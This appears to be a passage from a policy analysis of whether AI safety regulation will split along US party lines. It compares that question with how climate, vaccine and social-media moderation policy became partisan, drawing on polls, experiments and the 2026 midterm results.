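The same caution applies to the groups that set out to punish the industry's allies. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed eleven general-election candidates between them, counting Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, and all of them lost. Gage warns that nearly all were Republicans in a Democratic year. Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported, was an exception. A swing toward Democrats can't explain his loss, so his race is the best sign that the industry's money can damage a candidate.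 But it is only one race, and incumbents lose for many reasons.

AI may also have helped to cause the wave, which would make the two even harder to separate. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of respondents rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their choices, according to Gage. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links anger over data centers to Democratic wins in key races. Local ballot measures on data centers are cleaner evidence of that anger because they normally carry no party labels. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 such measures across ten states, though they were voting on buildings near their homes, not on tests for frontier models.

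### The loss of Republican allies

Public First backed Republicans so that safety rules would have champions in both parties, but four of its five winners in the table are Democrats. One of them, Wiener, wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, and he is likely to be among the best-known advocates of AI safety law in the new House. The Republicans who might have cosponsored a bill with him or supported one publicly lost. Voters in these races may never have heard of Public First's donors.

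This could make safety legislation look more Democratic in at least two ways. First, fewer Republicans will be in office to sponsor it. Second, a Republican who sees that four of the five Republicans Public First backed lost might decide that its support isn't worth having, though the wave probably caused those losses. Mike Rogers's loss in Michigan's Senate race could have a similar effect, because he had credited Amodei with convincing him that AI development must slow down. Despite that view, the pro-AI group Alliance for a Better Future had spent about $1 million to help him.

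But the Republicans who lost also included some whom the industry expected to be helpful. Leading the Future's candidates lost all three of the competitive general-election races it spent on, and the Alliance's other Senate candidates, Susan Collins of Maine and Ashley Hinson of Iowa, lost too. Fewer Republicans will arrive in Washington with either network's backing, so it isn't clear that the party's remaining members will be more hostile to safety rules than before.

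Republicans also don't need a super PAC's help to vote for state regulation or against a federal ban. The 52 Republican senators who rejected the moratorium in July 2025 voted a month before Leading the Future launched and four months before Public First did. Many had heard from their own governors and attorneys general, who wanted to keep their states' laws. Those officials can pressure a Republican senator in a way Anthropic can't, and some of them could oppose a federal safety bill that overrode state laws.

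## How climate and vaccine policy became partisan

Surveys and votes on frontier AI cover only a few years, too short to tell whether agreement between the parties will last. Climate and vaccine policy have much longer records. Democrats and Republicans once held similar views on both, then moved apart, and later governments reversed many of the rules. Companies and their leaders took part in both disputes, so their influence can be compared with that of politicians.

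### The climate gap since 1997

In 1992 a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed the United Nations' first climate treaty. Five years later, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats almost equally likely to think that the effects of global warming had begun. That had changed by 2008, when the sociologist Riley Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, compared a decade of Gallup's polls. The gap was wider still in 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

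| Say the effects of global warming have begun | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1997** | 46% | 47% | 1 point (Republicans higher) |
| **2001** | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| **2008** | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| **2010** | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| **2026** | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Up to 2008, the gap grew mainly because the share of Democrats who were convinced rose by 30 points, while the Republican share fell by 6. On the cause of warming, Republican views changed more than Democratic ones. Between 2001 and 2026, the share who mainly blamed human activity fell from 52 to 28 percent among Republicans and rose from 72 to 90 percent among Democrats.

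Dunlap found that the share of Republicans who thought most scientists believed in global warming rose from 39 percent in 1997 to 56 percent in 2008. Over the same years, Republicans became less likely to believe that its effects had begun, so a belief that scientists had grown more doubtful can't explain the shift.

The parties are just as far apart on policy. In a Pew survey from March 2026, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). That 56-point gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew has asked the question. By comparison, the parties were 22 points apart in the summer of 2026 on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

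### Who sent the first signals on climate

Politicians divided over the environment before voters did. According to Dunlap, the parties' voting records in Congress had differed modestly since 1970, and the difference became much more noticeable after Republicans won the House in 1994. In the mid-1990s, Democrats among the public were still only about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more environmental spending.

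The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a treaty under which rich countries promised to cut their emissions, made climate change a more prominent political issue. Conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh attacked the evidence for warming and the proposed cuts. Their main target was Vice President Al Gore, the best-known advocate of action on climate change. Dunlap thought these attacks had helped turn Republican leaders into skeptics, and that Republican voters had followed them.

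Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on the Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014, with a longer yearly series going back to 1986. They then used software to track possible causes of skepticism in news coverage, including messages from each party's leaders. Changes in skepticism were associated with these leaders' messages, especially those from Democrats, even among Republican voters. Merkley and Stecula concluded that Republicans had reacted against the Democrats' messages. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether such messages caused the reaction.

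Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, dismissed climate change during his first six years in Congress without looking into the science. He later said that all he knew was that "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it."

The polling evidence covers only 14 years, or 56 quarters. Democratic leaders also talk about climate change most when they are trying to pass a climate law, so Republicans may have been reacting to the proposed law, or to the campaign against it, as much as to the people proposing it. Nor can the Republican backlash explain Democrats' growing concern, which produced most of the early gap.

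Dunlap's explanation and Merkley and Stecula's are compatible. A Republican could learn from the news that Gore wanted emission cuts and from Limbaugh that the cuts were a bad idea. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) supports the part they share. It found that conservatives doubted global warming largely because of what political leaders and commentators said, and that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubt. Following the news had no effect on their views of evolution, where many conservatives also reject the scientific consensus. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, following political news shouldn't have mattered so much more for climate than for evolution.

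John McCain's campaign is harder to explain this way. As the 2008 Republican presidential nominee, he supported limits on emissions and had repeatedly cosponsored bills to impose them. Dunlap wondered at the time whether Republican voters would move toward their nominee. Instead, the share of them who thought warming had begun fell by 12 points in two years. McCain later backed away from the cause, and he was competing with louder Republican voices. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) describes a long series of Fox News attacks on climate science that coincided with the change among Republican voters. The recession probably contributed too, since belief also fell by 6 points among Democrats.

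A working paper by Magnus found that social pressure shaped opinion on climate change much more than the media did. This makes politicians' influence harder to measure, but that influence could still be large, because someone who never watches the news can pick up a party's position from neighbors who do.

### The same policy with different sponsors

*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) describes an experiment that tested what happens when only the sponsor of a climate policy changes. In a 2014 survey, 1,056 Americans each read about one of two ways to make polluters pay for carbon emissions. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Under a revenue-neutral carbon tax, the government taxes emissions and cuts other taxes by the same amount. Democrats had usually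 promoted cap and trade, while some prominent conservatives favored the tax.

The researchers told some people that House Democrats had proposed the policy and House Republicans opposed it. They told the others the reverse. Everyone then rated their support from −3 to +3.

| | Democrats propose it | Republicans propose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Democrats' support** | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| **Republicans' support** | −0.07 | 0.67 |
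| **Gap** | 1.52 | 0.18 |

Changing the sponsor removed almost all of the gap, while the choice of policy mattered less. People slightly preferred the tax to cap and trade, but Republicans didn't favor the tax, the conservative idea, any more than Democrats did.

As a share of the response scale, the sponsor's effect in Van Boven and colleagues' study was about three times as large as the messenger's effect in the geoengineering experiment. This is probably because the first study described a fight between the parties in Congress, while the geoengineering experiment varied the party of a single messenger. A lab leader's endorsement of an AI law is more like the single messenger, and a vote in which every Democrat supports the law and every Republican opposes it is more like the fight in Congress.

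People also overestimated how partisan others were. On average, they guessed that Republicans would rate a Democratic proposal at −0.82, when the real figure was close to neutral. Inglis described the same mistake among politicians. When he spoke about climate at a Republican conference in Utah, nobody asked a question, but people told him privately that they agreed that something had to be done. He thought they had kept quiet because one "loudmouth" would attack anyone who spoke up.

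Van Boven and colleagues also found that most Republicans in their 2014 and 2016 surveys accepted that climate change was real, so people can agree that a danger exists and still disagree about a law to address it.

### Companies on both sides of the climate fight

Fossil-fuel companies and their owners paid for much of the opposition. Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, collected 40,785 texts on climate change that skeptical organizations produced between 1993 and 2013 (World Economic Forum, 2015). Some themes, such as the idea that climate change is a natural cycle, became more dominant in the texts of organizations with corporate funding. In a companion paper, Farrell (2015) mapped 4,556 people with ties to 164 such organizations. Van Boven and colleagues cite research showing that ExxonMobil bought newspaper advertisements that cast doubt on climate science while widely acknowledging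 the risks in its internal documents.

Merkley and Stecula argue in Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that there is little evidence this campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way, and that signals from Democratic and liberal leaders deserve more attention. But few voters read a think tank's reports, and the companies didn't need them to. The reports could persuade politicians and commentators, who then persuaded voters. Company money may therefore have helped produce the signals that moved public opinion.

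Other companies asked Congress to regulate them. In 2007, General Electric, DuPont, Duke Energy and several more joined large environmental groups to launch the US Climate Action Partnership, which wanted a national cap-and-trade law. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), a detailed study of the campaign, the political scientist Theda Skocpol writes that cap and trade appealed to the partnership's leaders because economists had designed it around markets and some Republicans already liked it. The leaders also expected the companies to deliver Republican votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). They would need those votes because Democrats from coal and oil states reliably opposed carbon limits.

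The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, by 219 to 212. That summer, Tea Party protesters confronted Democrats at public meetings, and well-funded advertising campaigns put pressure on senators. The Senate's Democratic leader gave up on passing a bill in July 2010, when no version could get near 60 votes and no Republican senator would support any of them.

Skocpol thinks the partnership misread the Republican Party. She said in WGBH's *Will the Grass Be Greener in Obama's Second Term?* (2013) that by 2006 the party had a plan to discourage its politicians from compromising on cap and trade. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* agrees with her that the conservative movement had become more radical, and argues that business no longer had the most influence in the party. Inglis's defeat in the 2010 primary, where a Tea Party challenger beat him easily,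 supports this. He had voted against cap and trade in 2009, but had also proposed a revenue-neutral carbon tax and said publicly that climate change was real.

Well-known executives asked for limits on their own industry, but their support did not win over Republican leaders. This closely parallels what happened to Altman, Amodei and Musk in September 2026. But there is no sign that the executives in the climate campaign made Republicans more hostile to carbon limits. Skocpol does think the campaign provoked and mobilized its opponents, but they were reacting to a Democratic bill that seemed likely to pass.

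### Climate rules that changed with the president

Since then, control of the White House has decided much of American climate policy.

| Rule | Who adopted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Barack Obama joined without a Senate vote in 2016 | Trump left in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026 |
| Clean-energy tax credits | Congress expanded them in 2022 without a Republican vote | A Republican Congress ended or shortened many of them in 2025 |
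| Endangerment finding | The Environmental Protection Agency issued it in 2009, under Obama | The agency repealed it in February 2026, under Trump |

The Paris Agreement, a 2015 deal in which countries set their own emission targets, was the easiest to reverse because US presidents could join and leave it on their own.

The clean-energy tax credits were written into statute but lasted only about three years in full. Most of the factory investment they attracted went to districts with Republican representatives, and 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker in 2024 not to repeal all of the credits. The next year, only two House Republicans voted against the final bill that cut them. Medicaid expansion had survived an earlier repeal attempt partly because millions of people already had the insurance. But many clean-energy projects were still under construction, and a worker who might be hired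 in two years is less likely to complain than a patient about to lose coverage. Both the law that created the credits and its partial repeal passed through reconciliation, so neither needed 60 votes in the Senate.

The Environmental Protection Agency's endangerment finding, its formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, lasted 16 years. It gave the agency a legal basis for limiting emissions from cars and power plants. Trump's first administration weakened several of those limits but kept the finding, and his second administration repealed it.

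Courts could still restore the endangerment finding. The first lawsuit was filed within a week of the repeal. In June, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported another, in which environmental and health groups argued that the EPA had not followed proper procedure. By mid-August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, worries in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that the case will still be open when a new president takes office in 2029. A Democrat could then reverse the policy again. But if the Supreme Court first ruled that the EPA has no power to regulate greenhouse gases, only Congress could give it that power.

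A new administration can't always revoke its predecessor's rules. In June 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the Trump administration's attempt to revoke a Biden-era limit on soot (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). The EPA has regulated soot as an ordinary air pollutant for decades, so the rule had a firmer legal basis than most climate rules.

### How COVID-19 vaccines became partisan

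Before 2020, the parties hardly differed on vaccines. In a 2019 Pew survey, 86 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans thought healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public school. The gap was this small even though Trump had suggested a link between vaccines and autism in a 2015 Republican debate. By 2019, he was urging parents to vaccinate their children during a measles outbreak.

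A larger gap over COVID-19 vaccines appeared before the vaccines existed. In Pew's survey from the spring of 2020, 79 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans said they would get one. *Why are some people reluctant to be vaccinated for COVID-19?*, which surveyed Americans in May and June 2020, also found a strong link between party and vaccine intentions. The parties were already arguing about how dangerous the disease was and whether governments should close businesses and schools, and people's positions on those questions seem to have shaped their views of the vaccine.

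By September 2020, the share of people willing to get a Covid-19 vaccine had dropped by 21 points in both parties. Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, had just said that she would not take Trump's word that a vaccine was safe. Her remark may have discouraged some Democrats, but the equal drop among Republicans suggests that people in both parties worried the government was rushing the vaccine.

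The gap between the parties widened after Biden won. In February 2021, 83 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans told Pew that they had been vaccinated or intended to be. By September, 90 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans had received at least one dose, according to a survey by the health research group KFF. *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making*, a 2026 experiment on vaccine beliefs, notes that party now predicts COVID-19 vaccination better than education, race or health insurance does.

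Business leaders tried to stay out of the dispute. In September 2020 the chief executives of nine drug companies promised not to seek approval for a vaccine until large trials had shown that it was safe and effective. Pfizer announced its successful results six days after the presidential election, and Trump accused the company of delaying them to hurt him. Executives became more involved in the summer of 2021, when United Airlines, Tyson Foods and other large employers told their workers to get vaccinated. Republican politicians fought these mandates, and Texas Governor Greg Abbott banned them by executive order. But the partisan gap had already reached 27 points by February 2021, so the mandates can't have created it.

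The main federal mandate was also short-lived. Biden's administration ordered companies with at least 100 workers to require vaccination or regular testing, but the Supreme Court blocked the order in January 2022, while Biden was still in office.

### Whether Republican endorsements could help

Trump's administration had paid for much of the vaccines' rapid development, and he endorsed them on Fox News in March 2021. That month, Pink, Chu and colleagues recruited 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans to test whether such endorsements worked (*Elite Party Cues Increase Vaccination Intentions among Republicans*, 2021). Some saw Republican leaders, including Trump, endorse the vaccine, some saw Democratic leaders, including Biden, endorse it, and the rest saw neutral material unrelated to vaccines.

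People who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7 percent higher than those who saw the neutral material, and 7 percent higher than those who saw the Democratic endorsement. The Democratic endorsement didn't clearly change people's own intentions, but it made them less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated. This is a mild form of the backlash Merkley and Stecula describe on climate.

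Other evidence suggests that politicians had less influence. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* describes a focus group of Republicans who responded well to five facts from a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but not to advice from Republican members of Congress. They said Trump wouldn't persuade them either. *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries* cites an earlier study in which Trump's endorsement did not change Republicans' intentions to get vaccinated. The focus group is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what influences them and few like to admit they follow a politician. The earlier study is a more serious challenge to Pink and colleagues' findings.

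Facts could also persuade people without any party cue. In *Safety Messaging Boosts Parental Vaccination Intention for Children Ages 5–11*, a short message about safety raised Republican parents' average score for intention to vaccinate their children from 1.10 to 3.13, slightly above the Democratic parents' score. The message made no significant difference to Democratic parents, whose score was already 2.60 without it.

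Party leaders can probably widen a partisan gap more easily than they can close one. Trump's endorsement of the vaccines came after a year of argument about the pandemic, when he was no longer president. When he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed. If the same is true of AI, a Republican president who came to support mandatory testing after years of calling the danger a hoax might fail to persuade many of the party's voters.

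### The spread to childhood vaccines

The dispute then spread to vaccines that both parties had accepted for decades. In 2023, 57 percent of Republicans told Pew that schools should require childhood vaccines, down from 79 percent in 2019, although the measles vaccine itself had not changed. Support among Democrats was 85 percent, almost the same as in 2019.

This shift came before Robert F. Kennedy Jr. joined the Republican side. Kennedy, who comes from a famous Democratic family and had campaigned against vaccines for almost two decades, first ran for president as a Democrat and then as an independent, and endorsed Trump in August 2024. The Senate confirmed him as health secretary in February 2025, by 52 to 48, which for the first time gave him the power to change federal vaccine policy. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. The CDC had recommended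 vaccinating every child against 17 diseases, and in January 2026 it cut that number to 11. Medical groups challenged the changes in court.

The federal schedule is a recommendation, and states decide by law which vaccines schools require. Florida's government announced in September 2025 that it wanted to end all of the state's school vaccine requirements. Its health department could drop some on its own, but the legislature would have to repeal the rest. In West Virginia, a new Republican governor ordered the state in January 2025 to allow religious exemptions, but two months later the Republican-controlled House of Delegates rejected a bill to put them into law. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, all with Democratic governors, formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations, and advice that was once the same across the country had begun to depend on which party ran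 the state.

### What carries over to AI

Politicians did more than company leaders to divide the public over both climate and vaccines. The AI equivalent of Al Gore would be a Democratic president or nominee who made model testing a personal cause. Amodei and Brockman are far less well known and lead no party. The Democratic strategists who want 2028 to be "the AI election" may put more strain on Republican support for safety rules than any lab leader's donations do. Trump has added to that strain with his "hoax" post, which tied AI warnings to climate warnings and invited his supporters to extend their existing view of climate warnings to AI.

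Current agreement between Republicans and Democrats on AI safeguards offers limited protection against a partisan split. The parties had no gap on global warming in 1997 but were 35 points apart eleven years later. Their gap on school vaccine requirements grew from 7 to 28 points in four years. The gaps on AI guardrails and testing are about 5 points, and they could widen just as quickly if party leaders took opposite sides on a particular bill.

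Lab leaders could still have more influence than these histories suggest. The fossil-fuel industry's funding of think tanks and campaigns was less visible to voters than its advertisements, but it may have mattered more. Similarly, a donation to MAGA Inc. that no voter has heard of could affect what Republican leaders say about AI. Labs also know more about their unreleased models than outsiders do, whereas on climate and vaccines the public could turn to independent scientists with access to most of the evidence. If Republicans stop believing Amodei, or Democrats stop believing Musk, they will have fewer other ways to learn what the newest models can do.

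AI safety rules differ from climate and vaccine policy most in whom they affect. Opponents of cap and trade could tell families that their energy bills would rise and miners that they would lose their jobs. Vaccine mandates required people to get vaccinated or risk being fired. A law that makes a handful of labs test their models requires nothing of most voters, so it is harder for politicians to mobilize them against it. That would change if a safety rule took away something people use, as the export controls on Fable 5 did in June 2026.

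## How rules for social media platforms became partisan

Social media is a closer precedent for AI than climate or vaccines, because politicians have attacked and courted its best-known leaders, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, by name. Both men now also run frontier AI labs. In the climate and vaccine disputes, company leaders stayed mostly in the background.

### Zuckerberg and Chan's election grants

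State and local offices run American elections, mostly with their own money. In 2020 the pandemic forced them to buy protective equipment, find new poll workers and process far more mail ballots. Congress gave the states $400 million to help. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, committed up to $419.5 million more to two nonprofits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Funding for Election Administration* (2023). The Center for Tech and Civic Life received $350 million for grants to local election offices, and the Center for Election Innovation & Research received $69.5 million for voter education grants to states.

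The first of these nonprofits invited every local election office to apply and gave money to every eligible office that applied, according to Lal and Thompson (2024), *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?* The median participating county got about 81 cents per adult resident, while local governments typically spend about $8 per eligible citizen on elections.

Democratic areas applied much more often. About 65 percent of the counties where Hillary Clinton had won three-quarters of the two-party vote in 2016 received a grant, compared with about 30 percent of the counties where Trump had done equally well. Some of this difference came from the states. In Louisiana, for example, the secretary of state encouraged local governments to apply while the attorney general threatened to sue those that did. Counties with an elected Democrat in charge of elections were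 also more likely to apply than otherwise similar counties. Lal and Thompson couldn't tell whether these officials expected higher costs or wanted the grants more.

To estimate the grants' effect on the election, the researchers compared counties that received them with a mix of counties that didn't, weighted so that both groups' votes had followed the same path in presidential elections from 1992 to 2016. By their preferred estimate, a grant raised the Democratic share of the vote by 0.03 percentage points. An effect above 0.25 points was unlikely, and turnout barely changed.

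Even an effect of 0.25 points would not have decided the presidency. It would have added about 0.5 points to Biden's lead over Trump, less than the roughly 0.6 points by which he won Wisconsin. Without the grants, he could have lost his two narrower wins, Georgia and Arizona, and still had 279 electoral votes, nine more than he needed.

Many Republicans, however, thought the grants gave Biden "an unfair and perhaps decisive advantage", according to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. Critics called the grants "Zuckbucks", and a complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleged a "hidden motive" to increase Biden's vote. The critics were right that Democratic areas were more likely to get the money, but it is implausible that this changed the result. Lal and Thompson's study appeared in May 2024, after 28 states had restricted private election funding.

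### The state bans

No state restricted private funding of elections before 2021. Eleven adopted restrictions that year, and 29 had them by June 2026, according to Gaines, Gimpel and Reeves (2026), in *Public Opinion on Private Funding of Public Elections*. Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 22 of the 29 when the restrictions passed, according to the state-by-state list in Ballotpedia's *Laws governing the private funding of elections*. Democratic governors vetoed bans in Kansas and North Carolina, but Republican legislatures overrode the vetoes.

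| State and year | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 2021 | 31–29 | 16–14 |
| Florida, 2021 | 77–40 | 23–17 |
| Georgia, 2021 | 100–74 | 34–20 |
| Virginia, 2022 | 50–47 | 39–0 |
| South Carolina, 2022 | 109–0 | 39–0 |
| Utah, 2022 | 66–0 | 24–0 |

The votes were less uniformly partisan than the list of states suggests. Virginia's Democratic-majority Senate voted 39 to 0 for a ban. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor signed one as part of a compromise that increased public funding for elections. The Florida and Georgia bans were part of long election bills that Democrats also opposed for other reasons.

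Voters were less divided than legislators. Gaines and colleagues surveyed 1,031 Americans in August 2024 and another 2,000 that November. Among those who read no arguments for or against the bans, 38 percent in August and 34 percent in November wanted to prohibit private funding completely. Only 2 percent wanted to allow it without regulation, and many had no opinion. Party made almost no difference. But the question didn't mention the 2020 election or Zuckerberg, whose name had made the policy controversial. Party mattered more when Wisconsin held a referendum on a ban in April 2024. The ban passed with 54 percent of the vote. It won 57 of the 58 counties with more Republican than Democratic primary voters, but only 6 of the 14 with more Democratic ones.

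Zuckerberg's donations to election offices are the clearest case of a technology founder's money leading to new laws, and none of that money went to a party or candidate. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action came with a rule against using it to elect anyone, but such a rule may not protect a donor's reputation if one party appears to benefit. The state bans restricted donations to election offices but did not restrict Facebook's business. A backlash against AI donors could similarly limit their political spending without changing anyone's position on model testing.

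In an August 2024 letter quoted by Fortune (2024), Zuckerberg told Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, that he would not make a similar contribution that year. "My goal is to be neutral," he wrote. He acknowledged that some people believed the grants had helped one party, but said the analyses he had seen showed otherwise.

### The removal of Trump's accounts

Content moderation is how a platform decides which posts to remove, label or show to fewer people. Republicans distrusted it well before the election grants. In a Pew Research Center survey (2018), 85 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of Democrats thought social media companies probably censored political views the companies disliked.

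After Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter banned him permanently, and Facebook and YouTube suspended him. Florida and Texas, both under Republican control, passed laws that year to limit such decisions. Florida's law set fines of up to $250,000 a day for platforms that banned a candidate for statewide office. The Texas law barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed.

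Trade groups for the platforms sued. One federal appeals court blocked most of the Florida law, while another upheld the Texas law. In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and told the lower courts to examine everything the laws covered. A majority also wrote that a state can't override a platform's choices about its main feed to create what the state considers a better ideological balance.

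Congress had no more success. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and over good-faith decisions to take posts down. Biden called for its repeal in January 2020. That December Trump vetoed a defense bill partly because it didn't repeal the section, and Congress overrode the veto. But Democrats mostly wanted platforms to remove more falsehoods and abuse, which Congress could encourage by making them liable for harmful posts they leave up. Republicans wanted platforms to remove less, which Congress could encourage by making them liable for posts they take down. Neither party could pass its version, so the law stayed in force.

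Biden's administration also tried to act on its own in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. The department paused the board three weeks later, after Republicans objected.

The deadlock over platforms left an existing statute in place, but a similar deadlock over AI would leave frontier AI without a general federal safety statute, because none exists yet.

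### Why the parties disagree about false posts

*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) tests three explanations for why Democrats and Republicans disagree about removing false posts. They may disagree about which posts are false. People may protect falsehoods that help their own side (party promotion). Or one party may be more willing to remove falsehoods, whichever side they help (a preference gap).

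In the summer of 2021, the researchers showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false political headlines each and told them that fact-checkers had found both false. One headline favored the person's own party and the other favored the opposing party. One pro-Republican headline said that Biden had violated his own mask mandate hours after signing it.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
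| Would remove a false headline that favored the other party | 75% | 34% |
| Would remove a false headline that favored their own party | 64% | 34% |
| Saw removal of a false headline as censorship | 29% | 65% |

The preference gap was by far the largest effect. Democrats showed some party promotion, as they were 11 points less willing to remove a falsehood that helped their own party, but Republicans showed none. People rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate despite the warning, but the preference gap stayed about the same when Appel and colleagues looked only at people who agreed that a headline was false.

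*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) found something similar among 2,564 people who judged posts about elections, vaccines, the Holocaust and climate change. The poster's party made little difference to whether people wanted to remove a post. On all four subjects, Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts, and this difference remained among people with accurate beliefs about the facts.

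Better fact-checking therefore wouldn't have settled the dispute. The preferences may reflect deep values, or people may have adopted them from party leaders. Appel and colleagues note that a study from about 15 years earlier found Democrats more protective of free speech than Republicans, which suggests that the preferences can change. Their experiment took place only months after the platforms removed Trump, so it can't show how large the gap was before then.

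Republicans may also dislike moderation because it affects their side more. In Tech Policy Press, researchers responding to a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into "tech censorship" wrote that platforms' public rules on COVID-19 misinformation did not explicitly target political content. But such misinformation was more common in vaccine-skeptical communities, whose message had become aligned with conservatism, so enforcement affected those communities most. The election grants were also neutral on paper but affected the parties unequally. A testing law for frontier models has less of this problem because it doesn't delete any voter's posts.

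### Musk's purchase of Twitter

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, promising more free speech, and later renamed it X. He lifted the ban on Trump and relaxed some of the site's rules. Republican and Democratic users' opinions of the site then moved in opposite directions. The table's 2021 and 2025 figures come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site’s politics*, and its 2024 figures come from Euronews (2024), which reported an earlier Pew survey.

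| Users who say the site is mostly good for American democracy | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 17% | 53% | 58% |
| Democrats | 47% | 26% | 17% |

Most of the change came before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024. By then, Republicans' approval had risen by 36 of the eventual 41 points, and Democrats' had fallen by 21 of the eventual 30. Musk's politics may still have mattered, because he had been criticizing the left for some time, but he had also changed the site. In 2021, 61 percent of Republican users and 6 percent of Democratic users called the banning of users a major problem on the site. By 2025, 18 percent of Republican users and 33 percent of Democratic users did. The surveys covered only people using the site at the time, so some of the change may reflect who joined and who left.

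Opinions about moderation policy changed much less. Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online content* reports that 81 percent of Democrats in 2023 and 73 percent in 2025 wanted technology companies to restrict false information, even if that limited freedom of information. The share of Republicans who agreed stayed at about 47 percent. Democratic support for government restrictions on false information fell from 70 to 58 percent, while Republican support rose from 39 to 43 percent.

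Democrats' support for government restrictions was highest in surveys taken under Biden and lowest in those taken under Trump, so they seem to have cared who would enforce the restrictions. Both comparisons start after Musk's purchase, so they would miss any immediate effect it had. Still, Democrats came to dislike Musk's site while still supporting rules, and Republicans came to like it without becoming much more willing to restrict falsehoods. Opinions of frontier labs could likewise split by party while the gap on testing laws stays small.

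### Company rules that changed with the president

In his August 2024 letter, Zuckerberg also complained that Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook to take down posts about COVID-19. He wrote that Meta shouldn't compromise its standards "due to pressure from any Administration in either direction", as The Hill's *Zuckerberg says Biden officials ‘pressured’ Meta to ‘censor’ content* reported. House Republicans treated the letter as proof of what they had long alleged. A month earlier, Trump had said he wanted to put Zuckerberg in prison, according to Gizmodo's *Zuckerberg Vows to Stay Neutral This Election*.

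On January 7, 2025, less than two weeks before Trump took office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States and lift some restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. He said the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point" toward free speech. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said it "probably" was.

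Meta had other reasons to change. Fact-checking had drawn complaints for years. Fortune reported in August 2024, when Biden was still president, that the company had stopped demoting stories while fact-checkers reviewed them. But the timing of the larger change and Meta's gift to Trump's inaugural fund suggest that Zuckerberg was at least partly adapting to the new government.

Meta could make the change without a legislature's vote or a court's approval because fact-checking on Facebook had always depended on the company's willingness to continue it. Net neutrality, by contrast, was a public rule that federal regulators kept rewriting. Voluntary safety commitments by frontier labs have the same weakness as Facebook's fact-checking, since a lab leader who wants to please a new administration can drop them without waiting for anyone to repeal a law.

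### Why child safety kept support from both parties

The dispute over children's use of social media centered on the same companies and founders but did not split the parties in this way. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 9,750 adults from May and June.

| Measure | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Gap |
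|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on social media for under-16s | 59% | 54% | 5 points |
| Parental consent for minors' accounts | 89% | 83% | 6 points |
| Age checks | 81% | 76% | 5 points |
| Time limits for minors | 79% | 78% | 1 point |

Republicans were slightly more supportive of every measure, although they are usually warier of regulating business. A December 2025 Fox News poll found a wider gap on the ban, with 73 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats in favor. Almost everyone in that poll picked a side, while 23 percent of people in the Pew survey weren't sure. That doesn't explain most of the difference in the party gap, because leaving out the undecided would put support in the Pew survey at about 76 percent among Republicans and 70 percent among Democrats.

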